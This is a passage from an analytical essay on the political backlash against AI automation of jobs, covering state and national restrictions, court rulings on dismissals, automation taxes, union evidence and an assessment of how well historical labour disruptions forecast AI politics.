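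In New York, companies needed permission to run cars without a driver, so opponents only had to block a change in the rules. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 after talks with legislators and others (Bloomberg, *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had opposed the plan because it threatened jobs (Transport Topics, *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*).

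New York City also let a trial of eight Waymo cars expire on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*). The drivers succeeded without getting a law passed, whereas the Teamsters in California got two bills through the legislature and still lost, because the governor could veto them and his administration could lift the ban.

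### Therapy and dismissal by algorithm

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies cannot offer therapy by AI, and therapists cannot let AI make treatment decisions, though they may use it for scheduling and, with some conditions, for notes. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law, and the state said it would protect patients and therapists' jobs. The state can easily enforce the law against a firm that advertises an AI therapist, but people can still discuss their problems with an ordinary chatbot.

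California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. The California Labor Federation backed it on grounds of fairness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that it would have required employers to give notice of even harmless tools.

The European Union has gone further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. A directive adopted in 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The rule protects workers from unexplained mistakes but not from replacement. One manager could approve hundreds of the software's recommendations in a day, and a company could still automate its deliveries as long as a human signed the dismissals.

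### Dismissal law in China and notice in the United States

Chinese workers have used a general employment law to contest being replaced by AI. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Some employers argued that adopting AI was such a change.

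Arbitrators in Beijing rejected this argument in the case of a worker who collected map data, and the city's labour bureau published the case as a model in December 2025. A court in Hangzhou reached the same conclusion in 2026. The worker in that case checked the output of AI models and was dismissed for refusing a different job that paid 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. The arbitrators and the court both reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the result as an outside event and pass the risk to the worker.

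These rulings do not forbid AI. An employer can still retrain people, offer them reasonable alternatives or not replace those who leave. Severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an employer who dismisses someone unlawfully owes double, so a worker with eight years' service would be owed sixteen months' pay rather than eight. The worker can ask for the job back instead. Chinese courts are not generally bound by each other's decisions, so another city could decide differently. The government also promotes AI throughout the economy, which makes the rulings more a condition of adoption than an attempt to stop it.

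American law mostly requires notice of layoffs. Employers with at least 100 workers must generally warn them 60 days before a mass layoff or the closure of a site. In March 2025 New York added a question to its layoff form asking whether automation was a cause. In nearly a year, none of the roughly 160 companies that filed the form said yes, according to state records reported in early 2026. AI may have caused few of these layoffs, or employers may have seen no advantage in disclosing it.

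In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. They said they wanted to find out how AI was affecting jobs. The bill also covers positions left unfilled because of AI. It forbids nothing, and Congress has not passed it. Its definition of an AI-related layoff would depend on what employers say about their own motives, as New York's does, but later campaigns for stronger laws could use the regular figures as evidence.

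### Taxes on automation

A tax limits automation only if it raises the cost of replacing a worker. The firm in the example gains $800,000 over four years by replacing ten clerks, or $20,000 a year for each. A yearly tax would have to exceed $20,000 per replaced clerk, a third of a clerk's pay, to keep the firm from replacing them. A smaller tax would raise money but save no jobs at this firm.

In 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders each proposed a tax to share the gains from AI. Sanders's one-time tax on AI companies would not change the example firm's calculation unless those companies raised their prices. Warren's tax on AI infrastructure such as data centres would be more likely to raise prices, because it would add to the cost of running AI. Chueri and Törnberg count a robot tax as restriction when it is meant to discourage labour-replacing technology, and neither senator's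 proposal fits this description well.

Few governments have tried a real automation tax. The European Parliament rejected the idea in 2017. South Korea's measure of the same year, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation, by up to two percentage points.

There is a respectable case for taxing automation elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for equipment and software. A firm might therefore automate a task even when a person could do it at a lower cost before tax. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles later argued for a temporary robot tax that would last until workers too old to change occupation had left the labour force. Defining what to tax is difficult in practice.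 Industrial robots are easy to count, but the same AI system may help one employee and replace another.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override limits that states have set. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for a single national standard, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American firms and help China. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, and unions objected.

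The Senate first weakened the plan by tying it to federal money for broadband. Its sponsors then discussed shortening the ban to five years, with exceptions for laws on child safety and other subjects. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt at an override, this time through a defence bill, failed in December.

President Trump signed an executive order the same month. It created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the government considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also called for a bill to do it. The White House published its recommendations for the bill in March 2026, but Congress has not passed one.

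An override would also leave much of this opposition in place. The order said the proposed bill should not cancel state laws on child safety or, in general, data centre infrastructure. A ban on state AI laws would not cancel the actors' or dockworkers' contracts either, because these are private agreements. Laws like Illinois's therapy law would be more vulnerable. Even without an override, the threat of losing a lawsuit or federal money may discourage states from passing new laws.

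### Do unions and job protection slow automation?

The evidence on labour institutions comes mainly from industrial robots, and the findings at first seem to conflict. Silvio Traverso, Massimiliano Vatiero and Enrico Zaninotto compared nineteen Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer robots where the law made it harder to dismiss workers. Giorgio Presidente found more robots in countries whose institutions favoured labour in general, especially in industries with expensive plant that was hard to resell.

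The two results can both be right. A dismissal rule, like the severance pay in the example, raises the cost of replacing workers with machines. Strong unions and bargaining rights can raise the cost or risk of continuing to rely on workers. An owner of expensive equipment loses a lot of money when a strike leaves it idle, and may buy robots to prevent this, much as English mill owners commissioned a self-acting spinning machine during a strike. But countries differ in many other ways, such as their mix of industries, and neither comparison can rule out that these differences explain part of the result.

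Studies of wages agree more closely with each other. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that each extra dollar on the American minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.43 percentage points. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors studied machinery patents and found that a 1 per cent rise in low-skilled wages led to between 2 and 5 per cent more automation inventions. Minimum wages are therefore a poor way to protect people from machines, though they can still be worth having, since the job loss in the first study is small and many workers get a raise.

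Giving workers a voice in a company does not seem to block technology in general. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and AI tools for analysing data. The evidence is more mixed for German works councils, which employees elect and which employers must consult on many changes. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but that councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. Perhaps representatives welcome machines that spare people heavy lifting but resist those that monitor or replace them.

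Most of these results are correlations, and a successful firm may have both a works council and the money for robots. A German reform gives better evidence. Companies that became stock corporations before August 1994 generally had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while small companies that converted later were exempt. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups and found that worker representation increased investment in buildings and equipment. They measured total capital, not robots or AI, but the result counts against the common fear that owners will stop investing once workers share control.

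Rules that require employers to keep workers may deter the adoption of AI less than that of robots, because much AI costs little to install. If the system in the example cost $50,000 to install instead of $1 million, the firm would adopt it unless a rule required it to keep at least eight of its ten clerks. The dockworkers' requirement of one job per crane is a serious cost for a port that must also buy the crane, but a similar rule for office software would change an employer's decision only if it saved most of the jobs.

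## How well the historical pattern forecasts AI politics

The six predictions drawn from past disruptions have been fairly accurate for AI politics since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though it is too early to judge several of them. None of them included Americans organising against AI, and voting to restrict data centres, before it had displaced many workers.

The historical pattern's successes in forecasting AI politics should count for less because anyone who draws lessons from the Luddites in 2026 already knows that Hollywood writers won contract terms on AI in 2023, and may pick the lessons that fit.

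### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Verdict by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No national limit on installing AI or replacing workers for five years | Too early, but holding | No such limit in force |
| An existing body imposes the first restriction | Right | Italy's data protection authority, 2023 |
| Any enforced national restriction has organised allies who are not losing work | Too early | No national law against replacing workers |
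| Established unions with strike power win the first contracts, which favour current members | First part right, second part doubtful | Writers, actors, dockworkers |
| More protest where unemployment is higher | Untested | No suitable comparison |
| The party that gains most in exposed regions stresses trade or immigration over limits | Fits 2024, probably not 2026 | US elections |

The first prediction could still fail before November 2027 if its five years started with ChatGPT, but it has longer to run if they started when firms began to use AI on a large scale. In late 2025, only about 12 per cent of American workers used AI every day, according to Associated Press reporting cited in The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*.

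Italy came close to refuting this prediction. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company switched ChatGPT off there for about four weeks. The halt was national, but it covered a single product and concerned privacy and children's access, not jobs. The case also supports the second prediction, because the authority had existed since the 1990s. However, the second prediction was easy to get right, because a legislature usually needs years to set up a new agency.

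Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Digital rights groups, whose members were not losing work, had campaigned against emotion recognition, which fits the third prediction. However, the ban does not protect jobs, so it is weak evidence about who would support a law that does.

The prediction about unions was the most accurate. The writers, actors and dockworkers all had old unions that could stop production. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that bargaining can turn general rights into enforceable rules for a particular workplace, but that workers' responses to AI are uneven and cover only a minority of workers. The expected bias towards current members is less clear. In 1960 the West Coast guarantee covered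 only registered dockworkers, but the writers' new staffing rule and the East Coast's extra job for each crane could also help newcomers.

Nobody can yet say whether unemployment makes protest against AI more likely. Platformer (2026) reports that groups oppose data centres in 49 states, but these groups form where developers want to build, so their locations are weak evidence of how many local jobs AI could do. Marches against AI itself are still small. One of the largest drew hundreds of people in London in February 2026, up from a few dozen at the same organisers' protest a year earlier, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI techlash is a test of leadership* (2026).

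In 2024 Trump's Republicans won with a campaign about prices, immigration and tariffs, which fits the last prediction. But they gained votes in most of the country, so exposure to AI may have had nothing to do with it. In 2026 the Democrats gained in an election largely about the cost of living, and several of their winners had promised to restrict data centres. Such limits weren't the party's main economic promise, so the result does not strictly refute the prediction, but it counts more against it than for it.

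### Did the reaction come too soon?

The speed of the AI backlash is within the historical range. The local votes of November 2026 came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, and the first opposition to earlier disruptions often came quickly too. American musicians, for example, began their campaign against sound films about two years after the films appeared. Enforced national protection took longer, about nine years for German grain and 50 for the cotton mills, and there is not yet a national law against replacing workers with AI.

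The order of events is a bigger problem for the model. Displacement should come before unrest, but employers have so far blamed AI for very few job cuts.

People may be reacting to losses they expect. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that expectations about AI could disrupt society before the most capable systems arrive, much as a bank can fail simply because its customers believe it will. On this view, the perceived cause of a layoff can matter more than the actual cause.

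Fear of job loss has grown faster than job losses. *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026) cites a poll in which the share of Americans who feared losing their job to technology rose from 28 to 40 per cent in two years. In May 2026, graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he spoke about AI. About 70 per cent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to an Associated Press report cited in Daily Friend's *The AI backlash in the West is growing and China is thrilled* (2026). Most of these students had not yet started a career. But these reports don't show that the people who feared for their jobs were the ones who voted against data centres.

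AI also harms some workers before it causes unemployment. Chueri and Törnberg give the examples of a worker monitored by an algorithm and a worker whose employer prices their output against an automated alternative. Both keep their jobs but lose bargaining power, so they would not appear in a count of layoffs.

The opposition to AI also drew on an existing movement, much as New Deal politicians took up labour laws that unions had wanted since the 1920s. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, writes in Compact that many of the people who fought the proposed ban on state AI laws had already campaigned against social media, smartphones in schools and online pornography. They had won dozens of state laws and a Supreme Court ruling on age checks.

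Polanyi expected people to defend land as well as labour, so his theory can explain much of the fight over data centres even if no jobs are lost. A rancher who fears that a data centre will drain his well fits Polanyi's account of land better than any theory of automation.

The evidence refutes a strict version of the model, in which workers must be displaced before a backlash begins. A looser version, in which fear of displacement is enough, survives but is much easier to satisfy, because people have nearly always feared machines. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Three Big Points* that the debate about technology and jobs has hardly progressed in 200 years. American fears of automation in the 1960s led to retraining programmes and then faded in a boom. If AI causes few job losses by 2030 and opposition to it also fades, fear was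 not enough to sustain that opposition. If restrictions keep multiplying even where people have stopped worrying about work, something else must be causing them.

### Will society protect itself?

In The Ideas Letter, Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, uses Polanyi to argue that AI is nearly certain to cause political disruption and that countermovements will often be illiberal. His best argument is that voters turn to tariffs and migration controls because governments can still enforce them at the border, whether or not they are the best remedy. Companies are harder to tax because they can shift profits abroad or threaten to leave. His argument would explain why voters hurt by robots supported politicians who campaigned against foreigners.

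Shapiro expects the worst reaction in the United States, which promotes AI but insures workers poorly. The European Union spent 19.2 per cent of its GDP on social protection in 2023, though he thinks it will struggle to capture much of the profit from AI. China holds back driverless taxis partly to protect millions of drivers' jobs, but speeds up automation in elder care and other understaffed work. He considers this clever but brittle, because the state imposes the terms instead of negotiating them.

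Toscano makes a similar forecast from the right. He calls the effort to limit AI "natural, necessary, and inevitable" and argues that it splits the Republican Party between technology companies and the families, churches and workers who want protection. In a June 2025 poll by his own institute, voters opposed the ban on state AI laws by three to one, and Trump voters by two to one. Both forecasts deserve some credit because they appear to predate the votes of 2026, when opposition did cross party lines.

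"Inevitable" is still too strong, because workers won no protective law against six of the nine earlier technologies compared above. Shapiro also says that nobody can predict the exact form of the disruption, so little could prove him wrong. His comparison of countries is easier to test. So far, Americans have mostly used ballots, zoning hearings and union contracts, none of which is illiberal. A calmer Europe would not be enough to confirm his comparison, because Europe has fewer large data centres to object to.

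### When governments side with the owners

*The Technology Trap* (Frey, 2019) argues that the outcome depends on who gains from a machine and who holds political power. It distinguishes machines that help people do their jobs from machines that replace them. For centuries, rulers who feared unrest usually sided with workers against machines that would replace them. FEPS's review of the book, *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, gives the example of Emperor Francis I of Austria, who blocked new factories in Vienna in the early nineteenth century. Tech-Human's *The Technology Trap* explains that Britain escaped this "technology trap" because a rising commercial class had influence in Parliament and ministers thought factories were critical to the country's position in trade.

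Frey's theory explains why the government sent soldiers against the croppers instead of passing a law to protect them, and it seems to fit the US government today. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out how dozens of federal agencies would help the United States achieve "global dominance" in AI. Politicians in most of the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied also wanted to speed up AI adoption.

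Frey's theory works less well where governments disagree with each other. An English mill owner in 1812 could rely on troops from London, but Washington does not control the towns that refuse data centres. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the Republican advertisements against data centres in Wisconsin as a crack in Trump's coalition.

Today's workers can also vote, which few Luddites could do. At Davos in 2026, Frey said on a World Economic Forum podcast that democracies have more ways to correct themselves. He cited the American reaction to corruption and monopolies in the late nineteenth century, which produced a merit-based civil service and then the Sherman Antitrust Act. He warned that such corrections can take decades, and that the benefits of the first factories took about seventy years to reach most people.

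Frey also fears a backlash if AI disappoints. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes more bitter. He adds that heavy investment in AI infrastructure is pushing up interest rates, which could leave less money for public services.

### Runaway displacement or slow adoption

In a 2026 analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, described by Cameron, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek treat resistance as a factor in how many people lose work. They contrast a "runaway scenario" of widespread displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism keep AI from spreading everywhere and the effects on jobs remain manageable.

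A successful backlash makes the historical pattern harder to test. If opposition slows the adoption of AI, fewer people lose their jobs, and the data will show strong opposition alongside small job losses. The United States looked roughly like this in 2026. A forecaster might conclude from such data that the opponents' fears were unfounded, even if their opposition had prevented larger losses.

There is little sign yet that a backlash has slowed AI automation. Data centre construction was at a record high, and the laws and contracts that limit AI at work covered few people. Firms' own difficulties in reorganising work are more likely to slow automation, as they did with AT&T's dial telephones. The two scenarios have no probabilities attached, so neither can be judged right or wrong yet.

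*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of outcomes. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. It also includes the extreme scenario that Anthropic published before its share sale. A modest outcome could result from strong resistance or from weak technology, and readers could not tell which from the unemployment rate alone.

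### Can replaceable workers still resist?

A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Cinema musicians lost that leverage when soundtracks arrived, and AI could put many other workers in the same position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a substitute in which each citizen would hold a unique key to a share of computing power that only they could activate or lease. Withholding it would give people some of the leverage that workers now have when they withhold their labour.

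"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers a darker forecast. It argues that as AI replaces people in the economy and government, people lose influence over both, and that security forces equipped with AI can hold off a revolt. Jedlička objects that this treats people as passive while they lose power. He expects conflict earlier, and points out that many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better at organising than workers displaced by machines in the past. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

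The writers and actors won terms in 2023 because studios still needed them. Their success suggests that workers should bargain early, as West Coast dockworkers did in 1960, but it does not refute the fear that strike power will disappear. The advantage of bargaining early may be another reason why the reaction to AI began before the job losses.

Workers who lose the power to strike can still vote, sue and refuse planning permission. Landowners near a proposed data centre have leverage that automation does not remove. But that leverage is over construction, and they may trade it for cheaper electricity without gaining anything for office workers.

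### What is different about AI

Earlier machines mostly threatened manual or routine work. AI also threatens lawyers, accountants and consultants, who know how to lobby and whom politicians tend to know personally. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and harm roughly half of those. The threat to professionals should make the reaction stronger and push it towards courts and professional licensing. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which social workers supported, is a small example. But few professionals belong to a union, and many expect AI to make them more productive.

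Professionals may also be harder to placate with money. Frey thinks many knowledge workers are unprepared for a loss of status. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, found that only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A fifth would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. Among people who expected AI to harm their industry, those who worked for purpose, company or status showed the steepest rise in political pessimism.

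Jacobs concludes that income payments may be necessary but not sufficient, which would push policy from compensation towards restriction. But most workers in the same survey would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, which gives some support to compensation. Attachment to work for its own sake was also about as common in blue-collar jobs as in white-collar ones, so it doesn't set AI apart from earlier disruptions. The link with pessimism is only a correlation. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey.

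Speed probably matters more. Wooldridge notes that many ordinary Americans did not have electricity until four decades after Edison demonstrated electric light in 1879, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because ChatGPT used phones and networks that people already had, and trying a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a firm around it. But even a moderate difference in speed could overwhelm a slow legislature. Suppose, for illustration, that AI displaces 0.1 per cent of workers in the first year and twice as many each year after that. It will have displaced 3.1 per cent in total after five years and 51 per cent after nine. A nine-year wait for protection, as with German grain, would be far too long. Faster change therefore makes an early backlash more likely, but also makes the law more likely to arrive too late.

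Protesters cannot surround software as crowds once surrounded mills. Jedlička mentions attempts to sabotage AI by "data poisoning", or slipping corrupted material into training data, but so far this is a minor form of machine breaking. Data centres are easier to find, so people protest there, and restrictions apply to the buildings before they apply to the use of AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, welcome the debate over data centres but worry that it distracts people from the wealth and political influence of the companies that use them.

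Because a few very rich people own the AI companies, it is easier to blame companies instead of immigrants or foreign competitors. In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), the former labour secretary Robert Reich ties anger at AI to the fall in workers' share of the American economy, from above 65 per cent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 per cent in mid-2026. Much of that fall came before modern AI, so it is better evidence of a long-standing grievance than of harm from AI. The owners can also defend themselves by putting large sums into election campaigns, as they have done, and OpenAI has been courting state and local officials. Frey warns that strict regulation may even entrench the owners, because large firms can absorb compliance costs that ruin small ones.

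Fear of falling behind rivals pushes governments towards enablement, and Shapiro thinks it also makes them reluctant to agree on common taxes or standards. This has a precedent in Britain, where ministers backed the mills partly for the sake of trade. Governments can still impose some restrictions under this pressure. According to Shapiro, even China, the rival that is supposed to make delay too dangerous, has delayed driverless taxis.

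Concern about safety could matter most, because it gives displaced workers allies with their own reasons to oppose AI, which such workers have usually lacked. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at a Washington conference to demand a stop to AI, citing dangers to jobs and to the human species. Toscano would also count parents worried about chatbots and religious believers who object to godlike claims for machines. In an Ipsos poll he cites, 47 per cent of American adults agreed that AI is bad for humanity. Such allies make national restrictions more likely than they were for the handloom weavers, but their aims may differ from the workers'. A pause on more capable models would also delay the job losses those models might cause, much as limits on children's hours shortened the spinners' day. But a law that only required safety tests would still let an employer replace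 all its workers with a model that passed.
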